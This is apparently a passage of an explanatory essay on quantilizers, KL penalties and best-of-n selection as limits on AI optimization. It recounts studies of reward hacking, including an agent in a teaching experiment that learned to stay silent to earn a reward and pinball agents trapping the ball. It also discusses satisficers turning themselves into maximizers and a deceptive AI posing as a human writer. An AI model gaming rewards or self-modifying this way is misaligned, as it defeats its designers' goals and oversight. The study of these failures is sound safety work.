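Penalizing the agent's whole distribution, instead of each act, can make it randomize. The penalty is usually on its KL divergence from the base distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the reward after training differs more from the ideal as the errors in the reward grow and as this penalty weakens. Unlike the cap, a small KL divergence does not limit hidden harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence but are no more useful than the base model.

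An agent can raise its average score with little KL divergence by taking extremely high-scoring acts very occasionally. Suppose acts scoring 1,000 have a base probability of one in a million, and the agent raises this to one in a hundred. Its average score rises by about 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. If acts scoring a million have a base probability of one in a trillion, raising this to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 points, but the KL divergence is below 0.0002. The second change looks far safer by this measure, although it makes the acts ten million times as likely, compared with ten thousand times for the first.

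Cohen and colleagues find a related problem when the base is a learned imitator. After an unprecedented event, the imitator's predictions of what a person would do next are uncertain. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, an agent can then follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, even though the people being imitated might never behave that way.

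Some other measures are closer to the quantilizer's cap. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that imitating only successful attempts is equivalent to optimizing under a limit on the *chi-squared divergence*, which heavily penalizes giving much probability to acts that were rare under the base. Raising one act from one in a million to one in a thousand barely changes the KL divergence but adds about 1 to the chi-squared divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses *coverage*, the probability that a policy gives a response at least M times as likely under that policy as under the base. For a quantilizer with q = 0.05, coverage is zero for every M above 20. The paper proves that a form of best-of-n with a coverage-based penalty reduces exploitation of reward errors.

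A penalty can also give a guarantee if the designer knows enough about the errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* aims for a penalty large enough that the reduced score never exceeds the real value. If it succeeds, an agent can safely maximize the reduced score, because the act it takes is worth at least its reduced score. But the penalty must be at least as large as the error for every act the agent might take, whereas a quantilizer needs only a limit on the average error under γ.

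### Handing the job to a maximizer

An agent that chooses mildly may still build or become one that doesn't. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that a maximizer's expected score is always at least as high as a satisficer's, except where others penalize it for being a maximizer. So a satisficer with a complicated plan that meets its threshold could instead meet it by turning itself into a maximizer, which would then do the planning. If the agent can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out the original plan.

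BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, imagines a satisficer called Sally who wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to receive 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would turn down the 9 for 10 and so expect 9 before the toss, which means Sally can meet her threshold by becoming a maximizer.

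A satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, as other commenters objected, but it also has no reason not to. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it will equally approve of building a maximizer that it expects to reach the threshold.

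A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build a maximizer as a draw from the base distribution, however high that act scores. The hidden cost of building a maximizer includes the harm it later does, so the cost bound covers that harm too.

This protection comes entirely from the base distribution. A commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* argues that a quantilizer making a single choice is safe from this problem if it has a tight cost bound, because the bound would be false unless policies that build harmful optimizers had very low base probability. Such a bound is hard to get. If the base distribution simply favours policies with short descriptions, the same commenter expects policies that create optimizers to make up most of the top-ranked policies.

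Even a base distribution that resembles human behaviour may not favour the safer kind of successor. If people were equally likely to build a quantilizer and a maximizer, and building the maximizer scored higher, a quantilizer would rank that action above building another quantilizer.

The post itself gives a different reason for an agent to keep randomizing. Icard's argument against randomizing suggests that an agent with an ordinary utility function would remove the randomness from its own code. An agent that judges its choices by the worst case over a set of possible utility functions, as in Taylor's adversarial argument, can strictly prefer to randomize. The post proves that if such an agent updates this set in the right way as it learns, it never expects to do better by switching to another goal. This removes one motive for self-modification, but the limit on the errors is still an assumption.

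### The guarantees compared

In the table, C is again the largest hidden harm that any act can do, and m is the number of harmful acts in S. The second and third columns assume that the score can hide harm but not benefits. The last column assumes no limit on either hidden harm or hidden benefits.

| Rule | Upper limit on expected hidden cost | What the designer must know | Expected hidden cost for the school roof | Guarantee if neither harm nor benefit has a limit |
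|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | C | A limit on the harm of any one act | 1,000 | None |
| Uniform draw from S | C × m ÷ (number of acts in S) | The same limit, and a limit on the number of harmful acts in S | 990 | None |
| Imitator (q = 1) | k | A limit on the average hidden cost under γ | 0.1 | Expected real value of at least the average score under γ, minus k |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.05) | k/q = 20k | A limit on the average hidden cost under γ | 2 | None |

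## Choosing how selective the quantilizer should be

Lowering q makes a quantilizer more selective. It then draws only from better-scoring acts, so its expected score rises, but the limit on its expected hidden harm, k/q, rises too. Halving q always doubles that limit, even when it hardly improves the score.

To choose q, the designer can subtract one from the other. A q-quantilizer's expected real value is at least

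V(q) = expected score − k/q.

She should pick the q with the highest guaranteed value V(q). If V(q) is negative for every q, the agent should do nothing, since that has a value of zero.

For the school roof, where k = 0.1, this gives the following values.

| q | Plans the agent may take | Expected score | Cost bound (k/q) | Guaranteed value V(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 2.55 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
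| 0.4 | Ordinary, excellent and bizarre | 6.375 | 0.25 | 6.125 |
| 0.05 | Excellent and bizarre | 9.002 | 2 | 7.002 |
| 0.01 | Some excellent, all bizarre | 9.01 | 10 | −0.99 |
| 0.0001 | Bizarre | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

Lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to the expected score and reduces the guaranteed value by almost 8. A designer who looked only at the scores would keep lowering q anyway, because the expected score never falls as q decreases.

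### Why 0.05 is best for the school roof

Let u be the score of the next act in the ranking, just below the cut-off. If the designer raises q by a small amount δ to let that act in, the guaranteed value becomes

V(q + δ) = (q × V(q) + δ × u) / (q + δ).

This is a weighted average of the old guaranteed value and the new act's score, so it rises only if the new act scores above the old value. The designer should keep raising q as long as the next act scores more than V(q), and then stop. Later acts score no higher, so the guaranteed value cannot rise again once it has started to fall.

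For the school roof, V(q) is −990 when the agent takes only bizarre plans. The excellent plans come next, and each scores 9 and raises V(q), which reaches 7.002 once all are included. The ordinary plans score only 6, so adding them lowers V(q) to 6.125, and adding the idle plans lowers it to 2.45. The best q is therefore 0.05.

At the best q, the agent accepts the acts that score more than its guaranteed value and rejects those that score less. This gives the designer another way to find the cut-off. She looks for the value v at which

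Σ γ(a) × max(U(a) − v, 0) = k,

so that scores exceed v by k on average, counting acts below v as zero. With v = 7.002, the bizarre plans contribute 0.0001 × 2.998 and the excellent plans 0.0499 × 1.998, which add up to 0.1. She can estimate this average by scoring a sample of acts from γ.

The rule favours plain imitation when people's acts all score about the same. If even the lowest-scoring act is within k of the average score, being selective risks more than it gains. The rule can also show that no quantilizer is worth using. People's plans for the roof score 2.55 on average, and no score is negative, so if k were above 2.55, V(q) would be negative for every q.

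### If the designer is wrong about k

Suppose each bizarre plan really does 10,000 units of harm, so that k is 1, but the designer still believes k is 0.1. She sets q to 0.05 and expects a real value of at least 7. The expected hidden harm is actually 20, so the expected real value is about −11. If she had known the true k, she would have chosen q = 0.4, for a value of 3.875.

The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If k is 0.1 and she believes it is 1, she chooses q = 0.4 and gets 6.125 instead of 7.002. A designer who is unsure of k should therefore lean towards a high estimate.

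Even a small chance that she has greatly underestimated k should change her choice. The cost bound is proportional to k, so if she is unsure of k she can use its expected value. The choice q = 0.05 is best only while k is below about 0.15. If she gives a 6% chance to k being 1 and a 94% chance to it being 0.1, its expected value is 0.154, and q = 0.4 becomes better.

A designer can also easily underestimate k, because rare harms seldom turn up in a sample. If she examined 1,000 plans by real fundraisers, she would have a 90% chance of finding no bizarre ones. She might conclude that k is zero, but she could rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, k would be 3, and the agent should do nothing.

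### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

One critic argues that a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer that can use only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its plan. With q = 0.05, that is about 4.3 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of 20.

If the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best plan with an n-bit description has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more. A quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ must therefore choose that plan or one that scores at least as well. Conversely, a computer can generate a fixed list of pseudo-random samples from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of these samples is in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score, so a maximizer needs only about n bits to give the position of one on the list.

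The critic adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory, so quantilizing fails too if it amounts to the same thing.

The argument is right about how strongly a quantilizer selects, but which acts those bits of selection can reach depends on γ. The first half assumes that acts with short descriptions are probable, and under a human-like γ they may not be. For example, "Run whatever program raises the most money" is a short plan, but hardly any fundraiser would carry it out. The second half works for any γ, but a different γ produces a different list.

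In the school roof example, bizarre plans make up 0.99% of all plans, so with a uniform base distribution, 6.7 bits of selection make a bizarre plan certain. Under the human-like γ, the same 6.7 bits lead to a bizarre plan about 1% of the time, and it takes 13.3 bits to make one certain.

The comparison also covers only scores. A maximizer that always picks the same short plan can raise that plan's probability by any factor, so it has no cost bound.

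### Acts that people almost never take

The cap also limits how useful a quantilizer can be. Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer as roughly as capable as the best of a thousand people, though he warns against relying too much on the comparison. If none of the thousand could do a task, the quantilizer probably couldn't either.

Suppose one person in a billion would think of a certain brilliant plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 takes it once in 50 million decisions. To have an even chance of taking it, the quantilizer would need a q of at most two in a billion, and with k = 0.1 the cost bound would then be 50 million.

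A rare plan can still be worth aiming for if it is good enough. Suppose it has base probability p and score B, and no other plan scores as high. Setting q = p makes the agent certain to take it and guarantees a value of B − k/p. This is positive only if p × B is greater than k, so the plan must already add more to people's average score than their average hidden harm. For the one-in-a-billion plan, B would have to be over 100 million.

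This makes MIRI's example of an AI that must cure cancer look less encouraging. The cap that keeps the agent from spreading another fatal disease also keeps it from finding a cure that almost nobody would have tried. The plan can be new in its details, since many individually rare plans may together be fairly common. But people must have a reasonable chance of coming up with some plan that works.

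### Cutting off the very top

Because the highest-scoring acts may be the most suspicious, several people have proposed leaving them out, either by drawing from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile or by taking the act at the 99th percentile.

In the school roof example, an agent that discards the top 0.01% of the distribution and draws from the rest of the top 5% always takes an excellent plan. The plan's real value is 9, compared with 7.002 for the ordinary quantilizer.

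However, Taylor's assumptions do not require the cut. They limit the average hidden cost under γ but do not specify which acts carry it, so the excellent plans could be the harmful ones. Discarding the top removes the best scores and makes each remaining act more likely, which makes the worst case slightly worse. In this example, the guaranteed value falls from 7.002 to 9 − 0.1/0.0499 = 6.996.

That loss is small, so a designer who even slightly suspects that the harm is at the very top should probably accept it. Discarding more of the top plans loses more value. If the agent discards the top 1% and draws from the next 5%, a fifth of its plans are ordinary and the guaranteed value is 6.4.

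The cut makes sense if errors grow quickly towards the top of the ranking and the task does not require an extreme score. Stacking blocks may not require one, since a 99th-percentile way of stacking them is good enough.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built an artificial case of this kind. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to the true reward, except at the top, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Reversing only the top 5% was enough to hurt best-of-n. From about n = 50, a softer rule, which also sampled n answers but chose among them at random with a tuned preference for higher scores, earned roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would have drawn every answer from the reversed 5%.

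A designer who knows still more about the errors may not need to randomize. If she knows the distributions of real value and error, and the score is their sum, she can calculate which percentile has the highest expected real value and always take the act there. Gillen, who has worked on such cases, says the calculated percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. Without that knowledge, always taking the 99th-percentile act has the same weakness as always taking the same excellent plan, because nothing limits the hidden harm that one act could do.

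### Deriving q from a model of the score's errors

Gillen objects that designers don't know the hidden costs or how much of them to accept, so they will end up setting q by hand. He proposes deriving q from a test of how well the agent understands what people value.

In his proposal, the agent assigns probabilities to each plan's possible real values instead of giving the plan a single score. It might be fairly sure what a bake sale is worth and very unsure about forged payment orders. The designer tests these probabilities on plans from γ that the agent did not see in training and whose value people have judged. For each plan, she measures the agent's *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. She uses the results to get an upper limit on the average surprise under γ.

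Surprise takes the place of hidden cost in the cost bound. The designer adds a constant to surprise so that it is never negative. By the same proof, the average surprise under a quantilizer is then at most 1/q times the average under γ. She can use this to work out how wrong the agent's beliefs could be about the plans it selects, and what those plans would be worth in the worst case. The agent uses the distribution over plans with the best worst case. It becomes more selective as it does better on the test.

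The result is often a quantilizer. In some of Gillen's examples, though, the agent also avoids the highest-ranked plans, because its beliefs about them are too uncertain.

Gillen tried the method only on artificial examples, with a limit he made up. Real limits may be loose. He cites a theoretical bound that put an image classifier's error rate at up to about 16%, when the estimated rate was 1.8%. A loose limit errs on the safe side, and for the school roof even a tenfold overestimate of k lost less than one point. A test that happens to include no harmful plans is more dangerous, because it makes the agent too selective.

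One commenter on the proposal also expects people to override any such limit. Making the agent slightly more selective always brings some gain and usually little harm, so people may realize only afterwards that they have gone too far.

### How language models behave as selection gets stricter

Best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so researchers can make selection stricter by sampling more answers from a language model. They can then check whether true quality, such as the share of correct answers, rises along with the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that true quality can rise at first and then fall.

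*From Curiosity to Caution* reports some steep falls in accuracy for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school-level maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The last two columns give the results when the system lowered the scores of unusual answers, and when it ignored the reward model and took the least unusual answer.

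| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | With a penalty for unusual answers, n = 512 | Least unusual answer, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, strict selection by the reward model left almost no correct answers. The penalty recovered many of them, but the system did twice as well without the reward model. One high-scoring wrong answer was long and full of reasoning steps, which suggests that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked careful.

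How far selection can safely go depends heavily on the reward model. Using another small model, Phi-3-Mini, Huang and colleagues raised n to 8,192, which corresponds to a q of about 0.0001. On GSM8K, the smallest of their four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with Phi-3-Mini's answers without selection, while the largest raised it by 13.1%. On a set of advanced maths problems, all four improved accuracy, by 3% to 42%.

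*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the average scores matter most, and correct answers usually have the higher average. With many samples, the spread of scores matters more, because a group with more varied scores produces more extreme ones.

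If both groups of scores follow bell curves, the highest of n scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the group's average. Let d be the lead of the correct answers in average score, and let s be the amount by which the standard deviation of the wrong answers exceeds that of the correct ones. The wrong answers catch up when s × √(2 ln n) = d, which gives

n = exp(d²/(2s²)).

With s = 0.5, they catch up at about 7 samples when d = 1 and about 3,000 when d = 2. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow far stricter selection.

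Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They also devised a stopping rule that does not require knowing which answers are correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops sampling when the formula predicts that more answers will reduce accuracy. On problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more samples kept helping.

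A designer who can measure true quality on some examples has a more direct method. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They calculate the turning point from a set of answers with both scores and true rewards.

This kind of tuning works for common errors, such as wrong answers to maths problems, but is much less reliable for rare disasters. A school roof agent with q = 0.05 picks a bizarre plan once in 500 decisions, so 100 trial runs would have an 82% chance of showing no harm.

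With best-of-n, drawing more samples also makes selection stricter. A quantilizer can draw more samples without becoming stricter, because q can stay fixed. The coverage-based penalty in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also allows this, since the best policy under that penalty is a quantilizer.

The paper measures performance by how often the chosen answer beats one from the base model. Let ε be the rate at which the reward model misjudges which of two typical answers is better. The loss from these errors is at most about ε/q for the quantilizer, however many samples it draws. For best-of-n, this bound grows at least in proportion to n. The paper also proves that best-of-n is close to optimal if the designer picks the right n, and predicts that it will remain the usual method where she can.

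Strict selection can also make a safety filter ineffective. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard the answers a filter considers unsafe and return the highest-scoring remaining answer. The answers that pass form an acceptable set that includes a few unsafe ones. In a simulation, about 1 in 40 of the accepted answers was unsafe, but the unsafe answers' scores varied more than those of the safe answers. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted answers, which amounts to sampling from γ restricted to the acceptable set, kept the share near its original level.

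Wachi and colleagues then sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from a language model. With one reward model, Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%, although the answers and the filter were the same. They also tried a method that limits how far selection can depart from the filtered base distribution. With Beaver, this kept the share of unsafe choices closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, the share was 8.7%, higher than with best-of-n, because the method made less use of a reward model that tended to rank safe answers higher.

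## Obtaining a distribution of human-like actions

Choosing q is only useful if the designer has a base distribution γ. The school roof example assumes one, but a real designer has to obtain it, and MIRI notes that quantilizing depends strongly on how she specifies it.

### What the base distribution must provide

The expected hidden cost of an act sampled from γ must be low, because the cost bound multiplies it by 1/q. Good acts must also be likely enough under γ relative to harmful acts that score higher. Suppose only one fundraiser in 10,000 chose an excellent plan, and equally few chose a bizarre one. With q = 0.05, the agent would take an ordinary plan 99.6% of the time. With q = 0.0002, it would take an excellent plan half the time and a bizarre one the other half.

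These two requirements can conflict. A designer who wants more unusual plans might draw 1% of her samples uniformly from all 1,000,000 plans. This raises the probability of a bizarre plan from 0.0001 to about 0.0002, which doubles k. It doesn't make excellent plans more likely, because a uniform draw almost never produces one.

For rejection sampling, the agent must also be able to draw samples from γ, but it does not need to know each act's probability.

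People are a convenient source of acts, though not a required one, because most of what they do is fairly harmless and some of it works well. The designer can also choose which people to copy, and would do better with careful fundraisers than with a random sample of the public.

### Recorded demonstrations

The most direct source is a set of recordings of people doing the task. Each sample is one recording, such as a full account of how one school paid for its roof. An agent that only repeats recorded plans can do only what people have done before, but it has no suitable plan when its situation differs from all the recorded ones. To handle new situations, it needs a model trained on the recordings, and that model may produce actions that no demonstrator took.

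Strict selection also uses up recordings quickly, as Carey's 2019 experiments show. In three standard video game and simulation tasks, Carey gave the agent a score that differed from the designer's real goal.

| Task | Agent's score | Designer's real goal | What the reward maximizer did | Recordings | Top 1% of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 | 9 |
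| Hopper | Average forward lean of a one-legged robot | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Win points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there and nudged the table | 380 | 4 |

The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car games by hand. Carey and a student volunteer recorded Hopper in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. For each task, Carey trained networks to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of the recordings, ranked by the agent's score. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the score.

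The quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they did somewhat worse than the plain imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, while those with larger q did barely better than the imitator.

Carey's theory suggested that quantilizing would do best in Video Pinball. This is the only task in which the score can overstate the real value but not understate it, because the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the real value. In the other two tasks, the score can be too high or too low by any amount, so only imitation has a guarantee.

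But a guarantee describes the worst case, and Hopper was far from it. People who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the recordings with the highest scores were also better by the designer's standard. In Video Pinball, even the agent's own score did not clearly rise as q fell. The trained networks had apparently failed to learn what made the best recordings good, which is unsurprising if they had only four games to learn from. The Video Pinball result is therefore better evidence about imitation from scarce data than about quantilizing.

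The Hopper agents were not exact quantilizers either, because at each joint they used the average of the predicted movements instead of sampling one. If half the demonstrators bend a joint forward and half bend it back, the average keeps it still, which none of them does, so the cap of 1/q does not cover that act.

### Does a good predictor leave anything to choose from?

A model trained to predict people can supply actions for situations that were never recorded. Each sample is a prediction of what a person would do in the present situation. However, the more accurate the model is, the less its samples may vary. Suppose it predicts the chair of the parents' association so accurately that it gives her usual bake sale a probability of 0.99, and all plans that score higher a total of 0.005. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then chooses a higher-scoring plan only 10% of the time and otherwise holds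 the bake sale. With a perfect predictor, it would always do what she was going to do anyway.

A worse predictor would spread its probability more widely, but the extra spread would reflect gaps in the model's information instead of variety in what people do. If 5% of fundraisers write careful grant applications, a 5% probability for that plan reflects what real people are willing to do. But if the model assigns 5% to forging payment orders because it has no information about how fundraisers use online banking, that probability is no evidence that forgery is safe.

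The designer can get the useful kind of spread by having the model predict what a randomly chosen fundraiser would do, rather than what one particular person would do. She can also vary the circumstances slightly, for example by having the model predict the chair's choice when the chair reads the options in a different order or has just thought of a random word. People often pass over a good plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it harmful, and these small changes could lead them to think of it.

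The changes have to be irrelevant to the decision. Imagining a warmer room is harmless when the question is how to pay for a roof, but it produces bad advice about whether to wear a coat. Withholding facts from the predictor has the same drawback. A model that is not told the school is in debt will predict a wider range of plans, including some that a fundraiser aware of the debt would have ruled out.

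### Language models before reward training

A language model is first trained to predict text, much of it written by people. At that stage, each sample from the model can be a written plan. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a prompt that introduces the writer as a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task. The model then writes that person's description of how they intend to do it. The agent samples many such descriptions and chooses one from among the best.

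Further training a language model with rewards would spoil it as a base distribution. Such training moves probability towards high-scoring answers, including those that exploit errors in the reward, so the base cost could be much higher than that of human writing.

Even without reward training, the writer may not be who the designer had in mind. Some people who consider themselves good are not, and their plans fit the prompt just as well. Asking for an exceptionally capable writer adds other risks. The post gives the example of a brilliant biologist whose invention does great good but also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. As q falls, the agent draws on increasingly unlikely writers, one of which might be a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist.

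How often an action appears in writing is also a poor guide to how often people do it. Novels and newspapers often describe bank fraud, while most bake sales leave no written record.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a language model, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous, and drawing many samples takes a lot of compute compared with using a better model. A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that are not based on such a model, not safer than the model itself. They are meant for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worried more about unsafe training data than about the effect of selection. That priority seems right, because the cost bound already limits the effect of selection, but the designer cannot learn k by choosing q.

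Another commenter suggested feeding the model's outputs back into its training to gradually improve its representation of a fairly good biologist. If each round keeps only the top 5% of outputs, it can make an act up to 20 times as likely, and these factors multiply across rounds. After three rounds, an act could be up to 20³ = 8,000 times as likely as it was at the start, even if each round looked cautious.

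In June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published *Risk-Averse AIs*, an article on making AI systems less inclined to gamble. A reader on Forethought's newsletter asked whether they knew of quantilizers. One of the two men replied that quantilizers are a cool idea, but that how to train one is an open problem.

Anyone can easily quantilize a language model's answers by rejection sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. But each decision requires many samples, and each sample must be a complete plan that the agent can score in advance. Training a model to quantilize by itself would avoid this repeated sampling. The trained model would then have to stay within the cap on how much quantilizing can raise an act's probability, even for acts too rare to turn up in any test.

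### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator cannot rule out every act its demonstrators would never take. Their imitator considers every computable model of the demonstrators' behaviour, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrators.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first time a fundraiser gets access to the parents' bank accounts. For any of these programs, a second program can make exactly the same predictions until E happens and then follow a policy with a nearly maximal score. The second program is longer by Δ bits, roughly the number needed to describe E and the score. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

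Until E happens, the two programs predict the same actions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability goes to the reward-seeking policy, even if the demonstrators would never behave like that. This share is largest when the event and the score are simple to describe.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to someone for the first time last month with the simplest new thing that happened in her second month of life. The recent one is probably more complicated, but the difference grows extremely slowly. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

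They use this argument against a limit on KL divergence, but the main step also applies to quantilizers because it bounds a ratio of probabilities. The imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability it has under the reward-seeking policy. The reward-seeking policy therefore stays within the quantilizer's cap whenever q is at most 2^(−Δ). Since no rule within the cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, a quantilizer with such a q must score at least as well in expectation as the reward-seeking policy.

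With a moderate q the danger is smaller. If Δ is 10 bits and the reward-seeking policy has exactly its minimum share, about one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 follows it at most 2% of the time. A KL budget can be far more permissive. An agent allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) can make a kind of behaviour certain even if the imitator gives it a probability of one in 485 million. The same quantilizer could raise that probability to at most one in 24 million.

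The base cost can still rise sharply in a new situation. Suppose the imitator gives bizarre plans a probability of 0.01 once the agent has access to the accounts. Then k is 10 instead of 0.1, and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 empties the accounts 20% of the time.

Ordinary training does little to remove the small probability a model gives to actions people never take. It penalizes the model for giving low probability to the actions people do take, and a little probability elsewhere barely changes that penalty. If no fundraiser ever uses a bizarre plan and the model gives such plans a probability of 0.0001, its average prediction error rises by only about 0.0001 nats, which a designer would not notice.

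### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model that had not yet had any reward training. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from Mixtral's own behaviour.

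With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could do this only part of the time. In both cases, it used much of its budget early. Once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget.

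Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts. It rated Mixtral's own teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour that occurs in about one in 22,000 conversations certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who writes that he didn't want to be a bother. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people do this, as the theory predicts for simple behaviour. A quantilizer would need a q of about 0.00005 to make behaviour this rare certain.

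The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. It does not show that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and its training were too weak to test the general claim.

A reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested checking that the agent's output looks normal at several scales, from single words to a summary of the whole text. A summary in which the teacher ignored the student throughout would look odd, even though each blank line looked normal. The reader noted that this check would need testing, because an odd summary might not have a low probability.

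### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the demonstrators that is still reasonably plausible and gives each act the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the true model is among them, the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrators to perform any given act. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

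This would repair the cost bound. Let γ(a) be the true probability of act a, and γ′(a) the pessimistic one. A quantilizer that takes each act with probability at most γ′(a)/q also takes it with probability at most γ(a)/q. As long as asking for help does no harm, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q, where k is now the demonstrators' base cost. If real fundraisers never forge payment orders, the agent never forges them either.

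Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Using several trained models to stand in for the plausible ones may be progress toward doing so. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does without the imitator. Its agent maximizes expected reward but believes that rewards can be as low as −L, when they always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a great deal. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects a reward of 0.9 from continuing as before. A new scheme with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100 has an expected value of −0.01, so the agent rejects it.

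When the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a human or AI mentor. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own optimizing never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. The agent doesn't need probabilities for what people would do, but it needs safe mentors who are available when it calls on them. It also relies on an ideal form of reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly.

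### Sampling where several models agree

A designer with several imitators may not know which of them to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show how to combine them if she believes that at least s of them are safe. They are concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method works as follows:

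1. Pick one of the models at random and sample an answer from it.
2. Ask every model how probable that answer is.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all of them.
4. If the answer fails, try again. After R failures, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three assign the same probability to an answer, the method always accepts it. If one model assigns it 0.9 and the other two assign it 0.001 each, the method accepts it about once in 300 times.

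In each round, the chance of returning a given answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities. This is never more than its average probability under any s of the models, including the s safest. There are at most R rounds, so the chance of an unsafe answer is at most

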